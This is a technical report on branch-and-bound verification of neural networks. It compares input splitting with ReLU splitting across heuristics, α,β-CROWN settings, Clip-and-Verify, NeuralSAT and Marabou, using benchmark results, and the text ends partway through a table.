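To score a split of z, the heuristic computes the new linear bound on the output for each piece, going back only as far as z, which gives Az + c. It then replaces z with its stored lower bound if A is positive or its stored upper bound if A is negative, and minimises the result over the input box. This skips the layers between z and the input. The score is the worst result among the pieces. There can be more than two pieces, because a curve such as the sigmoid has no single natural place to cut. The score estimates the output bound after the split, as the full BaBSB score does for an input cut, whereas BaBSR's score does not.

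All these scores estimate the gain from a single split. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats FSB as the one-step case of a general method and tests the two-step case. For each shortlisted ReLU, the verifier simulates the split, uses an ordinary heuristic to choose a second ReLU in each piece, simulates that split too, and only then evaluates the result. In example A, a method that uses the split constraints would find no gain after one ReLU split and the full gain after two.

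Davis and colleagues built this into two verifiers. Marabou runs on ordinary processors and reasons about the ReLUs with a constraint solver. There, the method shortlists 10 ReLUs and counts how many unstable neurons become stable in each piece. If the counts are a and b, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1),

which rewards balance: counts of 5 and 5 score about 2.3, while 9 and 1 score about 0.8. At depth two, the verifier applies the formula to the scores of the smaller pieces. In α,β-CROWN, the method shortlists 15 ReLUs by BaBSR score and uses estimates based on the bounds. A split's own score S₀ is combined with the scores S⁺ and S⁻ from its two pieces as

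S₀ + ½·S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1).

Both versions look ahead only for the first five levels or rounds of the search and then return to their usual rule, because looking ahead can take more time than it saves. On an easy Marabou instance, it raised the total time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a hard one, it took 7 seconds but cut the total from 538 to 66 seconds.

How much lookahead helps depends heavily on the verifier. With BaBSR as the base heuristic, adding lookahead to Marabou raised the number of instances solved from 30 to 47 of 235 on NAP, a benchmark of properties defined by patterns of neuron activity. With Marabou's own heuristic, the number rose from 82 to 94 of 120 on NN4Sys. On four sets of 500 MNIST instances, the change ranged from 3 fewer to 11 more. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 instances, compared with 617 for FSB, and average speedups on properties that needed branch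 and bound ranged from 15% to 24%. So for a verifier that already computes real bounds for a shortlist of splits, looking a second step ahead saves some time but settles very few extra instances. Lookahead simulates only ReLU splits, although the general method does not seem to rule out input cuts.

### What a fair comparison needs

The raw scores for input splits and ReLU splits can't be compared with each other. In example A, x₁ gets a 2 from the simple input score, and both ReLUs get a 0 from BaBSR. Input splitting is better there, but that can't be concluded from these scores, because the same input score gives x₂ a 0 even though splitting x₂ is just as good as splitting x₁. A fair comparison would use the lower bound on f after each split, and three choices affect the result.

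The bounding method matters most. Both kinds of split need to be scored with the same method, and it must be able to use the information each split adds. A ReLU split may show no gain if the method ignores the split constraint, as plain CROWN largely does. An input split shows little gain if the verifier keeps the neuron ranges from before the split. In example A, if both ReLUs keep the range [−2, 2], the lower bound stays at −x₁, and the half with x₁ ≥ 0 still has a bound of −1. The best test is therefore to run the bounding that the verifier would use after the split, with the same number of gradient steps for each candidate.

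CROWN can make a useful split look harmful. Take f = ReLU(x) with x in [−1.2, 1]. CROWN's rule chooses a lower line of slope 0, so the lower bound is 0. If the verifier cuts the range in half, the rule chooses slope 1 on the upper piece, [−0.1, 1], and the bound there drops to −0.1. Davis and colleagues note this behaviour, and left one feature of their method out of α,β-CROWN because of it. The parent's bound still holds in both pieces, so when scoring the split, the verifier can use that bound wherever it is higher.

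The verifier then has to combine the bounds from the two pieces into one score. BaBSB and FSB use the worse bound, but Bunel and colleagues mention the better bound and the product as alternatives. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), which needs both upper and lower bounds, adapts BaBSB to pick the input that gives the best bound in any piece, and reports that this variant worked best for its problem. The choice of score can change which input ranks first. In the three-input example, cutting x₁ gives bounds of −3 and −3, while cutting x₃ gives −4 and −1, so x₁ ranks first by the worse bound but x₃ ranks first by the better bound or the average. Here x₁ is the right choice because the proof needs only −3.5 in each piece, and any improvement beyond that is wasted. A score that combines both bounds would therefore work better if it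 capped each one at the level the proof requires.

The right combination also depends on the hardware. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one ReLU split leaves pieces that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another leaves pieces that take 150 and 160. Both splits take 310 seconds on one processor, but on two processors the balanced split finishes in 160 seconds and the other in 300.

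Counting the neurons a split makes stable, as lookahead does in Marabou, would not work for comparing input splits with ReLU splits. Splitting x₁ in example A completes the proof but makes no ReLU stable, so it would score 0. A ReLU split always makes at least its own neuron stable in both pieces.

The amount of computation is the hardest thing to make equal when comparing the two kinds of split. After a ReLU split, verifiers normally reuse the ranges in earlier layers and update only the later ones, while an input split affects every layer. On ACAS Xu, recomputing the lower and upper bounds of every range after the first layer takes up to 500 bound computations. A ReLU split in the first layer can need as many, but one in the last layer needs none.

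Whether recomputing neuron ranges is worthwhile depends on the network. Bunel and colleagues shrank the input box around the minimum and compared the bounds with and without recomputed ranges. Recomputing gave tighter bounds, with a larger improvement on a deep ACAS Xu network than on a shallow CollisionDetection one. Recomputing can also help ReLU splitting. Their reluBaB did much better on ACAS Xu than Planet, an older tool with the same splits and relaxation, and they credit the recomputed ranges. De Palma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for larger convolutional networks. They compute neuron ranges once, at the start, and report that the extra subproblems this lets them process more than make up for the looser bounds. Computing ranges only once suits ReLU splitting but would remove most of the benefit of input splitting, so it largely commits a tool to ReLU splitting.

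One natural measure is the improvement in the worse piece divided by the time needed to bound both pieces. This would be practical on ACAS Xu, where 5 input cuts and 12 shortlisted ReLUs would require 34 output bounds per decision, plus the recomputed ranges. With 784 inputs, the cuts alone would require 1,568 bounds, so inputs would need a shortlist as well. Even this measure would reflect only the effect of the next split, so in example A it would make ReLU splitting appear useless when it is only slower.

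### Rules that score both types

Lu and Kumar remark that a verifier can use either type of split at each branching step, but there are few published rules for choosing between them. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) gives the most explicit formula. Its method assigns each unstable ReLU an error, the largest gap between its upper and lower linear bounds, and tracks how much of that error reaches the output. A ReLU's direct score is how much the output bound would improve if the error disappeared. Its indirect score covers the improvement in later neurons. For each later neuron, the method estimates what fraction of that neuron's error the split would remove and multiplies this by that neuron's own score.

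Inputs fit into the same scheme. An input has no error of its own, so its direct score is zero. For the indirect score, the estimated fraction for a later neuron is

|w|d/(2W),

where w is the input's coefficient in the neuron's linear expression, d the width of the input's range and W the width of the neuron's. This is the share of W that halving the input would remove, so it falls as more inputs contribute equally, in line with the argument for splitting ReLUs when there are many inputs. In example A the fraction is ¼ for both inputs and both neurons, which correctly treats x₁ and x₂ alike, and an added input like x₃ would get zero. The estimate is rough. Cutting x₁ narrows each range by a quarter, from [−2, 2] to [−1, 2] in one half, but the height of the upper line above the ReLU at zero falls by a third, from 1 to ⅔.

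Both kinds of score estimate a change in the same output bound, so a verifier could rank inputs and ReLUs together. However, the algorithm printed in Henriksen and Lomuscio's paper describes a ReLU split, requiring the chosen node to be at least zero in one piece and at most zero in the other. They report speedups of one to two orders of magnitude over other tools, but those figures are for the whole verifier and don't test the ranking of inputs against ReLUs.

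CLIPPER, the verifier for control systems in *Closing the Loop*, ranks input splits and neuron splits together. At each step, it computes the gradient of the bound with respect to every node it could split and picks the largest. The candidates are cuts to the system's starting state, which are input splits, cuts to its state at later times, and splits of neurons in the controller. This takes little compute but has the same weakness as the simple input score. For a linear bound the gradient is just the coefficient, so in the three-input example the rule as described would choose x₃. *Closing the Loop* tests CLIPPER on a competition for control systems, not on VNN-COMP. Its branching experiment compares cuts to the starting state with cuts at any time, but compares neither with neuron splits, so it gives no evidence that ranking the splits together picks the better type.

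No VNN-COMP tool appears to have a published rule that computes the bounds after its best input split and after its best ReLU split, then chooses the split with the better bounds.

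## How does α,β-CROWN choose?

α,β-CROWN, the winner of every VNN-COMP since 2021, does not choose between input splitting and ReLU splitting itself. The user chooses in a configuration file before the run. If the file sets `input_split: enable` to true, the tool splits inputs; otherwise it splits neurons. During the run it can change how it computes bounds and how it picks an input, but the split type stays the same.

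### The switch and its default

α,β-CROWN splits neurons by default. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example, tells MATLAB users to turn input splitting on by setting its option to true. They have to do this even for ACAS Xu, which has only 5 inputs. CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers, has one entry for α,β-CROWN with no configuration file and another for ACAS Xu with a file that turns input splitting on. Alberti added the second entry in *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files*.

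The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes no automatic choice either. According to the tutorial, users can combine the tool's verifiers and counterexample searches in different orders, depending on the problem. Its code examples change the time limit and the number of rounds but not the split type.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives separate algorithms for input splitting and ReLU splitting. According to a comment in the ReLU splitting algorithm, a subproblem may be split either way, so the method could in principle mix the two. In the paper's experiments, however, each benchmark uses only one type of split.

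### Advice for control problems

The tutorial, written for control engineers, is the closest thing to general guidance. It recommends input splits in the branch-and-bound stage for their problems, but doesn't give a number of inputs above which users should switch to splitting neurons.

Input splitting suits these problems partly because the inputs are usually the few variables that describe a physical system's state, such as position and speed. Their ranges are wide, because a proof of stability has to cover a whole region of states, whereas an image property usually allows only a small change to each pixel. The function to verify also combines the network with equations of motion, which may contain sines, products and quotients. Splitting the input into smaller boxes tightens the approximations of all these operations, while a ReLU split makes only one ReLU exact.

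The form of the property helps too. To prove that a controller is stable, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that falls as the system moves towards its target. The proof may need V to fall only where it lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. The verifier accepts only boxes, so the condition becomes that every x in the box satisfies at least one of

F(x) ≤ 0, V(x) > c₂ or V(x) < c₁,

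where F(x) ≤ 0 means that V falls fast enough. A small box that lies entirely outside the band between c₁ and c₂ satisfies one of the last two conditions, so the verifier can discard it whatever the controller does there. Input cuts produce such boxes directly.

Li and colleagues list neuron splitting among the advanced options for cases where the bounds remain loose. They mention β-CROWN for ReLUs and GenBaB for other functions.

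### The ACAS Xu file, line by line

The configuration file for ACAS Xu shows how much the tool can adapt without changing the split type. MathWorks reproduces the 2023 competition version, and Alberti's copy includes comments on some settings. Settings that appear in both copies have the same values, though one is named `share_alphas` in one copy and `share_slopes` in the other.

| Setting | Value | What it does |
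|---|---|---|
| `enable_incomplete_verification` | False | skips the separate bounding pass before branch and bound |
| `loss_reduction_func` | max | combines the bounds for several conditions by taking the largest |
| `num_outputs` | 5 | gives the number of network outputs |
| `batch_size` | 1000 | bounds up to 1,000 subproblems at once |
| `bound_prop_method` | crown | starts with plain CROWN bounds |
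| `beta-crown: iteration` | 10 | sets the number of gradient steps for β-CROWN |
| `alpha-crown: iteration` | 10 | sets the number of gradient steps for α-CROWN |
| `share_alphas` | True | shares slopes, for faster but slightly looser bounds |
| `branching: method` | naive | cuts the longest side of the box |
| `candidates` | 3 | sets the length of the shortlist in rules that use one |
| `input_split: enable` | True | turns on input splitting |
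| `enhanced_bound_prop_method` | alpha-crown | names the tighter bounds to use later |
| `enhanced_bound_patience` | 20 | sets when the tighter bounds begin |
| `enhanced_branching_method` | sb | names the input score to use later |
| `attack_patience` | 80 | sets when the later search for counterexamples begins |
| `sb_coeff_thresh` | 0.01 | sets a minimum coefficient for the sb score |
| `pgd_order` | after | moves the first search for counterexamples after the single-pass check |
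| `pgd_restarts` | 10000 | sets the number of starting points for that search |

The switch for the split type is `input_split: enable`. In `method: naive`, "naive" is only the name of the rule for picking an input, although Alberti's copy has the comment "Split on input space" next to it.

In each round, the tool bounds up to 1,000 subproblems with CROWN and halves the longest side of each one it cannot prove. The search starts from a single box, so it takes ten rounds of splitting to fill a batch, even if the tool proves none of the subproblems along the way. CROWN needs no gradient steps, so these rounds are fast.

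If the property is still undecided at the first patience value, 20, the tool switches to α-CROWN with ten gradient steps. It also stops splitting the longest side and chooses splits by the simple BaBSB score, |aᵢ|dᵢ, which is labeled `sb` for "smart branching" in the file. At the second patience value, 80, it searches for counterexamples again. Both values appear to be in seconds, since they fit within the benchmark's time limit of 116 seconds.

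These later stages may rarely matter. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the tool without their new method proved 138 ACAS Xu properties. It averaged about a second on 137 of them and took 19.2 seconds on the other, instance 73. If the runs used the same 20-second threshold, the only true property to reach the change was instance 65, which still timed out. The competition's machines may be slower, so more properties could reach that point there.

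The threshold of 0.01 addresses the weakness that example A exposed in this score, which ignores any input with a coefficient of zero. With the threshold, the score is

max(|aᵢ|, 0.01) × dᵢ.

Suppose one input has coefficient 1 and another has coefficient 0, and both ranges have width 2. Their scores are 2 and 0.02. If the coefficients stayed the same, the tool would cut the first input seven times before cutting the second. The threshold therefore prevents the tool from skipping an input indefinitely, but it rarely affects the early cuts.

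MathWorks warns that the file is meant for the competition's version of the networks, which divides distances by 60,261 and angles by 2π. The longest-side rule depends on the units, so the same file could lead to very different searches with and without this scaling. In the previous section's example, which used raw units, the rule cut a distance ten times before cutting an angle. After scaling, the distance is about 0.0025 wide and the angle about 0.032, so the rule would cut the angle four times before cutting the distance.

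Li and colleagues often prefer smart branching to the longest-side rule, but say it does not always help. The ACAS Xu file starts with the longest-side rule and uses smart branching only for properties that the first rule does not resolve.

Two of the settings seem to do nothing in a run that splits only inputs. β-CROWN's multipliers apply only to ReLU splits. A shortlist of three candidates is useful for a ReLU rule such as FSB, but not for finding the longest side of a box.

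### Split type by benchmark

Zhou and colleagues used the team's competition settings, so their tests also show which split type the team chose for several benchmarks. The last column shows whether they also tested cuts from a MILP solver, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds. α,β-CROWN still does the splitting when these cuts are used.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Split type | MILP cuts tested |
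|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | input | no |
| LSNC (stability of neural network controllers) | few, the state of the system | input | no |
| NN4Sys (database and video-streaming components) | 1 to 308 | input | no |
| oval22 (image classification) | 3,072 | ReLU | yes |
| CIFAR10 ResNet (image classification) | 3,072 | ReLU | yes |
| CIFAR100 (image classification) | 3,072 | ReLU | no |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | over 9,000 | ReLU | no |
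| Vision transformer (image classification) | 3,072 | neurons, including types other than ReLU | no |

The type of split mostly follows the number of inputs rather than the size of the network. The team splits neurons in the vision transformer, which has only about 76,000 parameters, and splits inputs in NN4Sys, which includes networks with up to 37 million parameters.

NN4Sys fits the usual advice least well. Its networks have up to 308 inputs, far too many to halve the range of each one, yet α,β-CROWN proved 194 properties with 4.4 million subproblems in total. Halving 23 inputs across the whole input box would create 2²³ subproblems, about 8.4 million, so each proof must have halved fewer than 23 inputs that way. Either the properties vary far fewer inputs than the networks have, or most of the inputs that vary don't need to be split.

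None of these tests runs the same benchmark with both split types, so they show what the developers chose but not how much worse the other type would have been.

### Clip-and-Verify

Zhou and colleagues' method, Clip-and-Verify, is now part of α,β-CROWN and works with both split types. It makes use of bounds that the verifier would otherwise throw away. When bound propagation fails to prove a property, it still produces a linear lower bound,

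f(x) ≥ a·x + c.

The property already holds wherever a·x + c is positive. The verifier only still needs to prove it where a·x + c ≤ 0, so it can cut away some of the rest of the box.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains the unproved part. To find the new limit for one input, it sets all the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy and solves for that input. It uses a short formula for each input and doesn't need an outside solver.

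The first example in this report shows how it works. There, x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], z = x₁ − x₂, and f = ReLU(z) − z/2 + 0.3. With slope 0, the first pass gives the lower bound −z/2 + 0.3, which is positive wherever z < 0.6. Only inputs with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.6 are left. Suppose the verifier cuts x₁ at zero and then clips both halves:

- In the half with x₁ ≤ 0, the constraint requires x₂ ≤ −0.6 and x₁ ≥ −0.4. Now z lies between 0.2 and 1, so the ReLU is always on and f is at least 0.4.
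- In the half with x₁ ≥ 0, it requires x₂ ≤ 0.4. Now z lies between −0.4 and 2, the slope rule picks 1, and the lower bound is 0.1.

One cut completes the proof with two boxes, where input splitting alone needed six.

Clipping after the cut lowers the upper limit of x₂ to −0.6 in one half, because x₁ can no longer be positive there. Clipping the whole box before the cut would have lowered the limit only to 0.4. Zhou and colleagues call this change in order "reordering" and tested it separately.

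Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself instead of replacing it with a smaller box. For a chosen neuron, it finds the lowest value of the neuron's linear bound a·x + c over the part of the box where g·x + h ≤ 0. It does this by maximising

D(β) = min over the box of (a + βg)·x + c + βh, with β ≥ 0.

For a fixed β, the minimum over a box is easy to compute. D is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints at −aᵢ/gᵢ, so the method sorts these values to find the maximum. The result is exact for one constraint. With several, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time and may not reach the best bound, but the bound it returns is still valid.

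Complete clipping's main advantage over a general solver is speed. On ACAS Xu instance 65, it took 0.0028 seconds per call, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds when limited to ten iterations. The average errors in the bounds were similar, at 0.00085 for complete clipping and 0.0007 for Gurobi.

#### Clipping after a ReLU split

For ReLU splitting, the constraint comes from the split itself. Bound propagation has already computed a linear upper bound on the neuron's incoming value z in terms of the inputs, z ≤ A·x + c. If a subproblem assumes z ≥ 0, every input in it must satisfy A·x + c ≥ 0. The linear lower bound gives a similar constraint for the subproblem that assumes z ≤ 0.

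Zhou and colleagues give an example with

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

where x₁ lies in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1]. The property is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) ≥ 0. Both ReLUs are unstable at first. In the piece with z₁ ≤ 0, relaxed clipping reduces the box to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7. The upper limit of z₂ then falls from 5 to about −2.7, so the second ReLU is off too and the output is exactly 0. Splitting one neuron has settled both.

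Clipping therefore gives ReLU splitting some of the benefit of an input cut without fully updating the neuron ranges. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Repeating bound propagation on this network can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the old linear bounds over the clipped box takes 0.3 seconds.

### What clipping gains with input splitting

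Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on what they considered the three hardest benchmarks that the tool solves by input splitting. Each cell gives the total number of subproblems and total time.

| Version | LSNC | ACAS Xu | NN4Sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million, 115 s | 7.2 million, 281 s | 4.4 million, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s |
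| Relaxed, reordered | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s |
| Complete | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.5 million, 169 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

With clipping, the number of properties proved stayed at 40 on LSNC and 194 on NN4Sys, and rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu.

Reducing the number of subproblems did not always save time. On LSNC, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the time by only 27%. On NN4Sys, it removed about half the subproblems but took 80% longer, because tightening individual neurons took more time than it saved. Relaxed clipping with reordering saved time on all three benchmarks.

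The ACAS Xu result depends heavily on two instances. Without clipping, instance 73 accounts for about three-quarters of all subproblems. Complete clipping reduced its subproblems from 5.5 million to 112,000 and its time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds. Instance 65 timed out without clipping and took 6.9 seconds with complete clipping. On the other instances, the average number of subproblems fell from 12,615 to 6,350, but the average time rose from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds.

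The 281-second total for the version without clipping also exaggerates the speedup. According to the paper, the totals cover only properties that the tool proved, but this version's times on individual instances add up to about 160 seconds. The difference is almost exactly the 120-second time limit, so the total probably includes the timeout on instance 65. Without that timeout, reordered relaxed clipping reduces the time from about 160 to 150 seconds and proves one more property.

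The benefit is clearer on harder control problems from outside the competition, which involve balancing a pole on a cart (4 inputs) and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane (6 inputs). The times come from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues' slides for *Clip-and-Verify*, and the time limit was three days per problem.

| Problem | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 27 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
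| Drone | timeout | 58 hours | 22 hours |
| Drone, larger region | timeout | timeout | 29 hours |

In these problems, only the points where V falls within a given band of values matter. The band is very thin in two of the three problems, and for the pole it runs from 0.2 to 0.20001. Most of the box is therefore irrelevant, and the linear bounds on V can help clipping remove that part without many cuts.

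Even so, the smaller drone problem took 1.1 billion subproblems with complete clipping, about as many boxes as you get by halving each of the six input ranges five times. Input splitting can thus be very slow even with six inputs if their ranges are wide and the proof needs small boxes.

### What clipping gains with neuron splitting

On the image benchmarks, clipping let the tool prove more properties. With β-CROWN bounds, the number rose from 119 to 126 on CIFAR100, from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet, from 60 to 63 on CIFAR10 ResNet and from 20 to 22 on oval22. The average number of subproblems per proved property fell from 1,536 to 153 on CIFAR100, even though the average with clipping includes the extra properties proved.

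Clipping also helped on the vision transformer, which contains functions other than ReLU. The share of properties proved rose from 59% to 61%, and the average time fell from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds.

BICCOS, another part of α,β-CROWN, strengthens bounds by using extra constraints learned from subproblems it has already solved. Adding clipping to BICCOS still raised the number of properties proved, from 121 to 131 on CIFAR100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet.

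For these networks, the tool has to limit complete clipping to a few neurons. It ranks them by part of the BaBSR score, which is also used to choose which neurons to split. On one CIFAR10 classifier, clipping 20 neurons per layer raised the number of properties proved from 84 to 86 and left the average time at 4.2 seconds. Clipping every unstable neuron reduced the average number of subproblems further, from 6,109 to 1,882, but the average time rose to 8.2 seconds and one property timed out. On LSNC, where the tool splits inputs, clipping every neuron was fastest and reduced the time from 13.4 to 7.7 seconds.

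## Which verifiers choose by the size of the problem?

Four VNN-COMP tools (OVAL, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and Marabou) have published rules for splitting inputs on small problems and ReLUs on large ones. α,β-CROWN leaves the choice to the user. Only Marabou has a published threshold, which is ten inputs.

### OVAL, PyRAT and Vibecheck

OVAL, a verifier from the University of Oxford, took part in VNN-COMP 2021, and Bak and colleagues reproduce its developers' description of it. On networks with medium or large input dimension, OVAL splits ReLUs. It chooses them with FSB, which computes bounds for a shortlist of candidates before each split. On networks with small input dimension, it "can revert to input splitting". The description doesn't define "small" or "medium", and the word "can" leaves it unclear whether OVAL switches automatically or the user has to select input splitting.

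Switching between input splitting and ReLU splitting would be useful in OVAL only if it also recomputed neuron ranges after each split. De Palma, one of OVAL's developers, avoids this recomputation on large convolutional networks.

PyRAT comes from CEA-List, a French research institute, and finished third in 2026. Its rule has changed. According to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, PyRAT could split inputs on "smaller networks and problems". For larger networks, the description mentioned GPU computation and a search for counterexamples, but no ReLU splitting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that PyRAT by then split ReLUs on larger ReLU networks, with the help of fast GPU computation. The team ran its 2025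 entry on a machine without a GPU, though, so the description covers more than what the tool did in the competition.

PyRAT's rule also has no numerical threshold, and it uses both network size and problem size, which conflict on TLL Verify Bench. The 2025 description adds that the verification mode can depend on the benchmark, but does not specify whether the program or the team selects the mode.

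PyRAT can use a heuristic called ReCIPH to choose which input to split. The competition reports include no formula for ReCIPH and no test of it. However, PyRAT's bounding method provides a natural way to rank inputs. It uses zonotopes, which represent each value in the network as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols that range over [−1, 1]. Each input has its own symbol, and each approximated ReLU adds another. The size of an input's weight in the output shows how far that input can move the output, so a tool could split the input with the largest weight.

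Like the simple BaBSB score, this ranking would ignore how much a cut tightens the approximations. On the other hand, zonotopes sometimes make a split unnecessary. In example A, the usual zonotope approximation replaces each ReLU(z) with z/2 + ½ + ½ε, where ε is a new symbol. The inputs then cancel, which leaves

y = 1 + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂.

This is never below 0, so the property holds without any split.

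Vibecheck finished second in 2026, one place ahead of PyRAT. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with the coding agent Claude Code. In a short description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, they say it combines several bounding methods with a MILP solver and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver "to handle splitting". They don't specify whether the branch-and-bound solver splits inputs, ReLUs or both. We can't infer a rule from Vibecheck's overall rank either, because it entered every benchmark, from networks with 2 inputs to image classifiers with 150,000.

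### NeuralSAT

In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer describe heuristics that automatically select the tool's algorithms based on the network and the property. For example, NeuralSAT focuses on splitting input ranges if the network has few inputs and on splitting neurons if it has many inputs, but they don't state the threshold. They present this automatic selection as part of their argument that NeuralSAT needs no parameter tuning.

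Neuron splitting is the main case, since Duong and colleagues note that most VNN-COMP networks have many inputs. It also fits the rest of the tool, which borrows its search from SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The README for NeuralSAT describes one true-or-false variable for each hidden neuron, which is true if the neuron is on. The search repeats these steps:

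1. Pick an undecided neuron and assume a state for it.
2. Work out which other states follow from the assumptions so far and from the rules already learned.
3. Compute bounds under these states and check whether a counterexample is still possible.
4. If it is not, trace the conflict back to the assumptions that caused it, store a rule that forbids the combination, and go back to an earlier point.

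The stored rule is called a learned clause. Suppose ReLU p receives x₁ + x₂ and ReLU q receives x₂, where x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. If q is on, x₂ is at least 0, so x₁ + x₂ can't be negative and p can't be off. Once the search finds this conflict, it can store the clause "p is on or q is off". Whenever it later assumes that q is on, step 2 turns p on too, without computing any bounds. The clause applies regardless of the states assumed for other neurons.

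The clause contains only neurons, but its validity depends on the input box. If x₁ could be negative, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0.5 would turn q on and p off. So if a verifier had reached this box by splitting a larger one at x₁ = 0, it could not use the clause in the other half.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) explains that clauses learned on a box remain valid on its pieces. An input split only adds constraints, so a combination of states that is impossible in the whole box is also impossible in each half. A verifier can therefore try the whole box first and, if that fails, reuse the learned clauses on both halves. The paper tests this on stability proofs for controllers. It excludes 189 queries that needed no input split, because reusing clauses could not have helped them.

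NeuralSAT's restarts also depend on where its learned clauses are valid. When the search gets stuck, the tool drops all its assumptions and restarts but keeps the clauses. This works for neuron splits because every clause holds throughout the original input box. With input splits, the tool would need to record the box in which it learned each clause, or stop reusing the clause outside that box. Duong and colleagues describe clause learning only for neuron decisions.

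The published ablation also covers only the neuron search, and none of the versions it compares switch to input splitting. Parallel search solved 17 hard properties of MNIST classifiers with a limit of 15 minutes each. Adding a MILP check for neurons that can have only one state raised this to 38, and adding restarts raised it to 48.

#### A comparison with α,β-CROWN's default settings

Another experiment by Duong and colleagues gives some indirect evidence on split type. They ran NeuralSAT on the 12 regular benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024, with 500 seconds per instance. They also ran α,β-CROWN twice, with its competition settings and with no configuration file. α,β-CROWN splits neurons by default, so the run without a configuration file presumably did so on every benchmark. The table shows the share of instances solved in each run, with the input counts that Ladner and colleagues list.

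| Benchmark | Inputs | NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN, competition settings | α,β-CROWN, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 100% | 100% | 65.6% |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 100% | 68.3% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100% | 100% | 60.8% |
| cGAN | 5 | 100% | 100% | 33.3% |
| NN4Sys | 1 to 308 | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.9% |
| Collins RUL CNN | 400 to 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
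| Dist Shift | 792 | 100% | 100% | 94.4% |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 43.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| CIFAR100 | 3,072 | 76.5% | 77.5% | 71.0% |
| Metaroom | 5,376 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 91.0% | 91.5% | 89.5% |

The default settings did badly on every benchmark with 5 inputs or fewer. On benchmarks with more than 308 inputs, they came within 7 percentage points of the competition settings, except on Metaroom. There, they proved nothing and missed all 7 counterexamples that the competition settings found, which looks more like a failure to run than a poor choice of split.

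This pattern is consistent with neuron splitting being a poor choice for networks with few inputs. But the team's files change about ten settings per benchmark on average, so the split type is only one possible cause. On ACAS Xu, the default version also missed 12 of the 47 counterexamples, and a weaker initial search could explain some of those misses. A run that changed only `input_split: enable` would show how much the split type contributes.

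There is better evidence for another size rule, in NeuralSAT's latest version. If a network has small, fully connected ReLU layers, the tool tries a MILP solver before starting its own search. The number of safeNLP properties it proved rose from 378 to 411 between versions, and Duong and colleagues credit the MILP step. The safeNLP network is very small, so network size can affect how a verifier works even when the number of inputs doesn't decide the split.

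### Marabou

Marabou is the only verifier whose size rule includes a number, and its developers have also compared the two split types directly. The rule applies to Marabou's Split-and-Conquer mode, which divides a problem among several processors. According to *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), Marabou starts by dividing the problem into as many pieces as there are processors and gives each piece a time limit. If a piece runs out of time, Marabou divides it into four and gives each new piece 1.5 times as long. Every timeout creates four new attempts, so when the property is true, fewer than a quarter of all attempts can end in a timeout.

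Marabou splits a piece only after a solver has worked on it for some time, whereas the branch-and-bound loop in α,β-CROWN splits a subproblem as soon as its bound proves too loose. Marabou therefore creates far fewer pieces. The solver also splits ReLUs inside each piece, whether Marabou made the piece by splitting an input or a ReLU, so the choice between the two affects only how Marabou divides the problem into pieces.

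For inputs, the simplest rule is to cut the longest range. For ReLUs, Marabou uses a score called polarity. If a ReLU's incoming value lies between l and u, its polarity is

(u + l)/(u − l).

A ReLU with the range [−2, 2] has polarity 0, and one with the range [−1, 3] has polarity 0.5. Marabou chooses ReLUs with polarity near 0, because splitting them is more likely to produce two equally hard pieces, which keeps both processors busy. It considers only the first 5% of the ReLUs that are still unstable, counting from the input side, because more of the network depends on them. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, the candidates would be 15 neurons in the first layer.

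#### What the experiments found

The 2020 experiments used three sets of problems. The ACAS Xu set has four properties to check on each of the 45 networks. The TinyTaxiNet set has two networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a small camera image. The third set has three deep but narrow MNIST classifiers. Each run had an hour and eight processor cores, except that the version without division ran on one core. The table shows how many problems each version solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

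| Set | Inputs | Problems | No division, one core | Dividing by input | Dividing by ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
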